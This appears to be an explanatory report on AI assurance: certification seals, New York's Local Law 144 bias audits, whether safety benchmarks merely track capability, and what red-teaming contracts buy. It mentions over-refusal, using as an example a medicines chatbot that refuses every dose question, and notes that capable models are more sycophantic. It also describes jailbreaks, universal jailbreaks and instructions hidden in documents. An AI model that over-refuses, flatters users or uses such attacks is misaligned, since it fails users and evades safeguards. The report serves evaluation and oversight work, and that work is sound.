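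Not every experiment found an effect. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems, and that trust rose only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may help explain why sellers like to use the names of respected institutions.

People may also change their minds once they use a system. In *Certified But Imperfect* (Wischnewski, Scharmann et al., 2026), 644 people worked with an AI system that looked for bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.5 against 3.2) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did. But the certificate also helped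 people follow the AI's advice when that advice was correct.

In most of these studies, researchers asked people about products that do not exist. The participants were mainly members of the public, whereas a hospital's purchasing team might ask for the full report. It was also reasonable for participants to trust a label after researchers had told them that experts backed it. The experiments still show that a label can raise trust when people know almost nothing about the examination, as is the case for most buyers.

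### Do reputation and liability keep sellers honest?

Economists have good reason to doubt that worthless labels can last. Buyers should eventually notice that such a label means nothing and ignore it, and sellers should then stop paying for it. A certifier that wants to stay in business would therefore have to protect its reputation.

Edelman gives two reasons why this argument can fail. Some users may never learn that a seal is worthless, and others may learn slowly. Slow learners judge a seal by the companies that held it years ago, so the good reputations of early members make bad companies that join later look trustworthy. TRUSTe's history fits this pattern. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The trend is only suggestive, because he had to judge the early members by how they behaved years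 later.

BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal did not succeed either. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 seals and had a backlog of applicants, partly because its checks took time. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

Reputation can even give a certifier a reason to be less accurate. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, a theoretical paper, considers a certifier with no competitors. A reputation for accuracy attracts good sellers but can drive away bad ones, who also pay fees. The certifier therefore profits from being more accurate up to a point, after which it may profit from being less accurate. A second certifier reduces this problem if each seller applies to only one of them, but can worsen it if sellers collect several certificates, as AI suppliers often do.

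Whether repeat business keeps a certifier honest depends on who the repeat customer is. A developer comes back to the same certifier every year, which gives the certifier a reason to please the developer. A hospital group that buys dozens of AI systems could give the certifier a reason to be strict. If three systems with the same certificate turn out badly, the group can stop accepting that certificate and tell other hospitals why. But it has to notice the failures first. *Certified But Imperfect* suggests that people correct their trust when they can see mistakes, though it could take years to see enough of the medicines chatbot's mistakes.

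Making examiners pay for their errors would help. Akerlof suggested guarantees as one remedy for hidden quality, and the insurance that AIUC sells alongside its certificates for AI agents is a step toward such a guarantee. By contrast, the terms of the trust-seal issuer TRUSTe forbade users to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine, another issuer, disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care, but notes that similar claims against auditors and rating agencies have had mixed success.

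A penalty also has to be likely. Gujarat's auditors could lose their licence for a false report, but more than a quarter of their audits still contained one. They behaved differently once engineers began repeating their measurements. Partnership on AI lists liability among the forces that create demand for AI assurance. But a developer that fears a lawsuit might want a thorough audit or just a document to show the court. Which one it buys depends on whether the court will ask how the auditor did the work.

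### How far this applies to AI

The figures from Gujarat and TRUSTe are not estimates for AI. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries, and Edelman studied a scheme that relied heavily on self-assessment. The "Safe AI" badge in the pharmacy example resembles TRUSTe's seal fairly closely. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is different, because an accreditation body supervises the certifier and bans it from consulting for its clients. Under those rules, careless firms could pass much less often than they apparently did with TRUSTe. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and in Gujarat, qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not make up for that.

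The two studies also apply to different parts of the market. Edelman's is most relevant to voluntary labels, where careless firms can apply more often than careful ones. If the law makes every firm undergo an examination, *q* and *r* are equal and that problem disappears. Examiners can still be lenient, as they were in Gujarat's compulsory scheme.

Gujarat's solution is harder to apply to AI in some respects. An engineer who repeats a pollution reading measures the same chemical at the same outlet and compares it with a legal limit. AI examiners have few agreed limits, and the developer may have updated the model since the original test. Honest reports also changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was ready to act on them, whereas many AI audits go only to the client. But repeating a test is easier with AI if the developer keeps the old version of the chatbot. A second examiner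 can put the same 1,000 questions to it in an afternoon, without visiting a factory or waiting for a laboratory. Reformers who want to change how AI auditors are paid can therefore adopt Gujarat's repeat checks at little cost, provided that someone has the right to demand access.

The most useful missing number is *b*, the share of careless firms that pass. No AI certifier appears to have published it, and it would be hard to calculate because the certifier would need another way to identify careless firms. Certifiers could more easily publish how many applicants they refuse each year, which would at least give buyers reason to suspect a scheme that had never refused anyone.

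## What did New York's compulsory bias audits show?

New York City was the first place in the world to require employers to get independent bias audits of the AI they use in hiring and publish the results. The city began enforcing the requirement, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Vendors such as HireVue and pymetrics had already bought audits voluntarily. In principle, compulsory audits avoid one weakness of voluntary labels, which may attract careless firms more than careful ones. But employers in New York decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so they still have considerable choice over whether to get an audit.

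### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an *automated employment decision tool* to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, decided which tools count. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a software score and an interview equally could therefore be exempt, even though giving the score slightly more weight would bring it under the law.

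The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, according to its 2023 guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*.

Employers must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of their website. The summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the results by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law does not require results by age or disability. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide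 one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no pass mark and, according to the department's guidance, "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In the department's example of a completed audit, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", Asian women score above the median a third as often as Hispanic men.

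Some news coverage gave a different impression. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes an outlet that said companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". It also reports that employers and vendors described the audits as more complete than they were. This is the expectations gap again, since an employer can truthfully advertise that its tool "has had an independent bias audit" whatever the auditor found.

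### How to work out an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer's tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70, and the men's is 1.

American employment regulators have long used the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. A ratio of 0.70 would therefore be a reason to investigate, but neither 0.70 nor 0.85 would prove whether the employer broke the law.

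A correctly calculated ratio can still mislead readers, because the city lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps small employers with few applicants, but the combined figures can hide a problem at one employer.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Employer B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.50 |
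| Both together | 26 of 100 (26%) | 34 of 100 (34%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse than men at both employers, and at B they are half as likely to be selected. Yet in the combined figures women do better, and the men's ratio is 0.76. This happens because most of the women applied to A, which selects a far larger share of its applicants. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

Employer B could post the combined audit as its own if it had given the auditor its data. It could do so even if A were hiring nurses and B programmers, because the department does not require the employers to be filling similar jobs. The summary must explain where the data came from, but Gerchick and colleagues found that published audits often did not make the pooling clear.

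Missing data can matter just as much. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, giving women a ratio of 0.90, and rejects another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's true ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were men, women would have the higher selection rate and the men's ratio would be 0.74. The audit must report the number of such applicants but leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below four-fifths after accounting for missing data.

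For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how far scores fall above or below the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two rates is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But the 20 highest scorers could all be men, and an employer that interviews only those 20 would interview no women. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, and they published this criticism before the city began enforcing the law.

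### The search for published audits

Employers post their own audits, and the city keeps no central collection. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how many employers had posted audits by recruiting 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

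| | Employers | Audit reports | Candidate notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both a notice and an audit report. Students, who probably kept looking longer than a real applicant would, found the search slow and frustrating. They often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report.

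The posted audits don't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody outside these companies knew how many of them used a tool that the law covers. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported that only 18 of the 391 had "complied", but the other 373, more than 95%, did not necessarily break the law. If 20 employers used a covered tool, and the 18 that posted audits were among them, then 90% of covered employers had published one, but if 200 did, only 9% had.

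Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider finds no audit but cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They list seven possible explanations. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided its tool is exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have chosen not to publish its audit. It might have notified candidates by email or post, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Or it might have put the documents somewhere the students did not look.

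Only some of these explanations would involve a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. An employer that does this does not have to publish audit results.

The sample does not represent all employers in the city either. Most of its companies had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants. The researchers also deliberately included employers already known to have posted audits, which probably made posting look more common than it was.

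A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had found more audits by early November 2024, but still only 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a program that only stores applications needs no bias audit. Some audits disappeared during the study when employers replaced them with the next year's version at the same web address.

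### Why most published results look good

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the reports they found, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors told the same research group that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

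These clients' behaviour makes financial sense. A poor result could help a rejected applicant sue, and a federal discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* also warned that litigators or competitors could collect the details of published audits, and the article notes that people might misunderstand the statistics.

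The auditors' accounts are the best evidence that some employers broke the law, because an employer that keeps using a covered tool must publish its audit. But the auditors did not give the clients' names or number, so their accounts do not show that violations were widespread. The researchers also found that one employer had removed from its website a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

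Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since a ratio based on a handful of people can be misleading. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The exemption is statistically sensible, but it leaves some of the people the law was meant to protect with the least information.

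### Faults in the drafting

Much of the trouble comes from how the city wrote the law and its rules. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools it covers. In the last round of public comments, civil society groups often asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the department kept it.

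A narrow definition spares employers from auditing software that has little influence on who gets a job, and may encourage them to rely less on automated scores. But the software's influence depends on what happens inside the company, which applicants and researchers cannot see. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that produces a simple score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

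The law also makes employers responsible for the audits, even though vendors usually hold the data auditors need. The city chose this approach because it has limited power over software companies based elsewhere. Auditors described having to press vendors for data, and some said confidentiality agreements made it harder to get.

The rules give little guidance on what makes an audit adequate. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that their own firm would never do this.

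### How far were the auditors at fault?

Some of the conduct described in the interviews broke clear rules. In a few early audits, the auditor was another department of the employer's own company, on the theory that it was independent, although the city's rule excludes anyone employed by the company being audited. Auditors also reported that people in the industry were guessing applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, although the city prohibits audits based on inferred data. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male and half female, but that doesn't show which applicants the tool rejected.

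The interviewees also disagreed about whether auditors should advise their clients. They offered four kinds of service: preparing a company for an audit, conducting the audit, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that someone else's audit was done properly. Some thought an independent auditor should never give advice. Others said they could not do a good audit without first helping the client improve its data. Both positions are reasonable, though the accredited scheme for ISO/IEC 42001 bans certifiers from consulting for their clients.

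The auditors could fairly answer many of the criticisms. They had to perform the calculation that the city prescribed, often with data that vendors supplied reluctantly, and the law gave them no power to make anyone publish the result or fix the tool. Some did more than the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who conduct these audits, treats checks on a company's governance and risk assessment as necessary preparation for the required calculation.

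Several interviewees also said that the audits had helped inside companies. Clients that had denied that bias was possible began to discuss it once they saw the figures, and some gave auditors fuller access after early results suggested a problem. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better. These accounts come from people who sell audits, and only some of the 42 people invited took part, but the accounts are specific enough to be credible. The company that stopped using its tools in New York is further evidence that the law changed some decisions.

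### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested its complaint system and re-examined some of the department's work. They called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

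The complaint system performed badly. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, says that staff made 12 test calls and that the department received only two complaints in two years.

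Many violations would go unreported even if the helpline worked. The department asks people who complain to name the tool and its type, but an applicant whose employer sent no notice may not know that the employer used one.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how results were posted. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations. The department had not used its own formal procedure for its reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so they don't show how many other companies should have published one.

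The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. A shortage of published audits does not prove widespread violation, but the department was unlikely to find evidence of it while most test complaints were misrouted and its own reviews missed problems that the Comptroller's staff found.

It is less clear how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that the department could act on its own initiative and rarely did. The law's text does not require a complaint for enforcement. It lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations, but gives no specific power to demand an employer's records. The department could at least have examined published audits more carefully and checked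 whether employers renewed them each year.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better staff training, closer reviews of audits and monitoring of the annual deadline. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

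### Developments in 2026

The department has since gained a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over early in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani also expanded its budget and staff. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools. The law firm says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could help uncover hidden tools. But by early December, the department did not appear to have announced any fines under Local Law 144.

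Illinois takes a more direct approach than New York. Since January 2026, its human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), so employers there cannot comply just by publishing a ratio.

New York has not added a pass mark, but New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools and other algorithms affect employees. To learn whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, researchers would need selection rates from before and after the audits, including from employers that published nothing. They would also need the rates for human recruiters, because a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 could still improve on the people it replaced.

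## Do the tests and tools sold as safety measure safety?

New York told its auditors which ratio to calculate. Most other examiners have to choose their own tests, and one option is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Suppose a consultancy runs the medicines chatbot through a well-known safety benchmark and reports a score of 85%, up from 70% for last year's version. The developer would like to advertise the new version as safer, but the score may have risen only because it is better at answering exam questions of any kind.

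### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren and colleagues investigated this possibility in 2024, with models that are now old. They wanted to know whether the models that did best on ordinary tests of ability also did best on safety benchmarks. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This gave them a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
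2. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They used *principal component analysis* to find the set of 12 weights that best separates the models. Multiplying a model's 12 results by these weights and adding them up gives its capability score.
4. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

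The capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that did well on one ability test usually did well on the others.

The measure of agreement in the last step is *Spearman's rank correlation*. If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then without ties the correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five chatbots rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. The correlation can range from −100% for exactly opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

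For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates this closely with the capability score is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
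| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safety rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
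| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The figures for GPQA and QuALITY are less surprising than they look. Safety researchers borrowed these question-and-answer tests to study how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, but a model can score high on either test without any supervision. TruthfulQA is more problematic because its name suggests that it measures honesty, but a model can raise its score just by knowing more facts.

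Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to a model's general ability. A developer could improve those scores by training a larger model, then present the improvement as safety work.

Sometimes the scoring rule causes the problem. A chatbot is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure of this, the Brier score, has two parts. The first is the squared gap between the chatbot's confidence and its accuracy. In a simple right-or-wrong case, the second is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its accuracy. Suppose one chatbot is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each, but the second part is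 0.24 for the first chatbot and about 0.05 for the second. Since a lower score is better, the second chatbot appears to be better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% for a measure that leaves out the second part.

### When a better model is also a safer one

One objection is that a gain in ability can be a gain in safety. A chatbot that is better at pharmacology and at interpreting questions should recommend fewer dangerous doses. Customers benefit from that whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger model.

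Ren and colleagues accept part of this. They write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and that a safety property closely tied to capability will probably improve as models do. They conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability will not solve. They also point out that other risks get worse. The more capable models in their study contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

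The pharmacy manager therefore has to separate a claim about results from a claim about their cause. A high correlation between benchmark scores and ability doesn't refute the claim that "this version gives fewer dangerous answers than the last one." But a rising score is poor evidence that "our safety programme made this version safer" if any larger model would also have scored higher. The developer could support the second claim by testing the same model before and after the safety work. Ren and colleagues mention this practice but doubt that people will stick to it once a benchmark becomes popular.

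A low correlation with ability doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that awarded points at random would be useless, but it would also have almost no correlation.

### What later tests found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They used two checks from the social sciences: benchmarks said to measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, and their rankings should agree less with those from benchmarks said to measure something else.

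Many safety benchmarks failed the first check. Among tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content, two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often had a correlation close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with one another, which supports Ren and colleagues' main finding with a larger set of models. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

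Models' accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, followed their scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark for which companies report results when they release a model.

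Two benchmarks were more likely to give similar results if they used the same format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by another AI model, than if they supposedly measured the same concept. A seller could therefore change a client's ranking by changing the test's format.

These results do not prove that the benchmarks are badly made. As Desai and colleagues point out, a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't correlate. A chatbot could treat men and women alike and still give worse answers in Polish. Some tests also worked as intended. Benchmarks for *over-refusal* detected that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones as well. A buyer needs scores for both refusal and over-refusal, because a medicines chatbot that refused every question about doses would get a perfect mark for refusal and be no help to a parent with a feverish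 child.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying "safety" ability explained only 47% of the variation in the results, while three separate abilities explained 77%. One overall safety score would hide the fact that a model was strong in one of these abilities and weak in another.

Tests of AI agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each record is safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines *precision* (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with *recall* (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

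F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.690, which is higher than that of five of the 21 models with valid results. The model that was best at recognising harmless records, o3-mini, got 97% of them right but had an F1 of only 0.702.

Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three of the benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came second to last at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in its data, and last at recognising harmless records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it isn't capable of completing the task. This is the reverse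 of the problem that Ren and colleagues described. A buyer who later switched to a more capable model might lose the apparent safety.

A consultancy that chose among these benchmarks after seeing the results could truthfully advertise very different models as ranked first. But the tests still provided some information. AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models give in to jailbreaks, after adjustment for the models' general knowledge. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so this correlation is a good sign that AgentHarm captures that behaviour.

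The study also shows how small samples can mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

### The claim that 38% of governance tools are faulty

Critics of the assurance market can cite a 2023 review for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reports that 38% of AI governance tools contain faulty methods. It defines an AI governance tool broadly, as something people use to map, measure or manage the risks of AI systems, so a questionnaire can qualify as well as software.

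Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 items, mostly from governments and international organisations, and found that 18 met their definition. Seven of the 18, or 38.9%, mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods that other researchers had criticised:

- SHAP, which divides the credit for an AI system's output among its inputs, using a formula that game theorists devised for sharing winnings among players;
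- LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simpler model to the system's behaviour in similar cases;
- the four-fifths rule, the American employment test behind New York's impact ratio, including software that builds in its 80% threshold.

Kaye and Dixon cite research on how to fool SHAP and LIME, and an AI professor they interviewed called LIME unstable. They object to the four-fifths rule mainly when people apply its threshold outside American hiring, without a legal basis for doing so.

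But the seven tools relied on these methods to very different degrees. AI Verify, a testing program from the Singapore government, runs SHAP in its software. Chile's standard terms for buying AI only mention LIME as an option for suppliers. The United States Government Accountability Office counted as one of the seven because it named AI Fairness 360, a software package that includes the 80% threshold, as an example of guidance to consider. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a catalogue that counted as a single tool although 15 of its entries involved the methods.

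The 38% figure therefore means that seven of the 18 documents and programs Kaye and Dixon selected referred to a disputed method. They did not run the tools to check for wrong answers, and because their sample was not random, the percentage is not an estimate for governance tools in general.

The 38% figure is even less informative about commercial products. Kaye and Dixon state that they did not examine all the tools from industry, and the tools in their main sample came from public bodies. They cite an earlier study of 18 companies selling automated hiring assessments, three of which explicitly mentioned the four-fifths rule. So some sellers use the rule, but nobody can work out how many from the 38% figure.

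Both critics and sellers can exaggerate about AI safety, and this figure changed as journalists repeated it. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* gave the sample correctly but described the tools as including "faulty fixes", which sounds as if the tools had failed a test rather than mentioned the fixes in a document. TechRadar's *AI governance is now an even bigger problem* said in its headline that "most governance tools" were limping along, although seven is fewer than half of 18.

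The review's more useful finding is that a method can spread without its instructions. Programmers turned an American rule of thumb into code, others put the code into free software, and governments elsewhere recommended the software. A bank in Singapore could apply an 80% threshold without knowing where it came from. Kaye and Dixon recommend that every tool come with a description of its suitable and unsuitable uses and the results of any tests of the tool itself. Buyers of commercial compliance software could ask for the same information.

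### What a red-teaming contract buys

Red-teaming can reveal problems that no benchmark includes, but exercises are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that practices varied in purpose, what testers examined, the resources available and what happened to the results. They warned that treating red-teaming as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater".

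Both of these invented contracts would allow the medicines chatbot's developer to say, "We hired outside experts to red-team our product."

| | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The public website | The model with and without its safety filters, its instructions and past complaints |
| Time | One tester for a day | Four testers, two of them pharmacists, for three weeks |
| Attacks | 200 prompts from a published list | New prompts, long conversations, several languages, instructions hidden in documents, and questions from confused customers |
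| Report | A letter confirming that the test took place | Every successful attack, with the number of attempts and how serious it was |
| Follow-up | None | The testers repeat the successful attacks after the developer's fixes |

*Access* limits which faults testers can find. With *black-box* access, they can only send questions and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders can do much more if they can inspect a model's internal workings, retrain it and read the developer's records. For example, one attack in Ren and colleagues' study builds a string of text piece by piece, using the model's internal calculations to choose each piece. A tester without that access can try strings that worked on other models, but if those fail, that is weaker evidence that no better string exists. Black-box testing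 is still a fair imitation of what an ordinary customer can do.

Testing time matters because a model that is harder to break can look safe in a short test. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports how long the institute's own red-teamers took to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules. Between two generations of models, that time rose from minutes to several hours, an improvement of about 40 times. Yet every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. A team with only one hour might have broken the older model and found no universal jailbreak in the newer one.

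The choice of attacks can make a test too easy. Ren and colleagues found that models' resistance to some older, fixed sets of trick questions rose with their general ability, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not. A developer could therefore pass an old test by switching to a more capable model and still be open to new attacks. The pharmacy manager also needs to know whether anyone tested for honest mistakes, because a tired parent who types "ml" instead of "mg" behaves very differently from someone seeking instructions for a poison.

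The report should at least identify what the testers examined. Academic researchers often leave this out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) reviewed published evaluations of language models. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. Among full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before they answer, 21.2% stated whether that feature was on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. These papers studied what AI can do and were not safety work done under contract, but a red-teaming report with the same omissions would leave the manager unsure whether it applied to the chatbot now on sale.

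Without these details, a buyer who hears "we red-teamed it" learns only that somebody tried to make the product fail. A developer may have good reason to withhold some successful attacks, since criminals could copy them. It can still publish how many hours the testers spent, what kinds of attack they tried, how many attacks worked and how many still worked after the fixes.

### A fault that paid testers helped to fix

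Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test it. Several told the Financial Times that the company had offered them about $100 an hour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the experts' work led the company to collect extra training data so that the model would refuse requests for help with making dangerous chemicals. In the company's example, an early version listed ways to make such a chemical from household supplies, and the released version refused the same request.

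A buyer of red-teaming should want this kind of result, because the testing changed the product. However, the evidence for the fix comes from OpenAI, and one refusal does not show how the model would have responded if the request were reworded. An independent retest with new wording would have been stronger evidence.

### What a clean result leaves open

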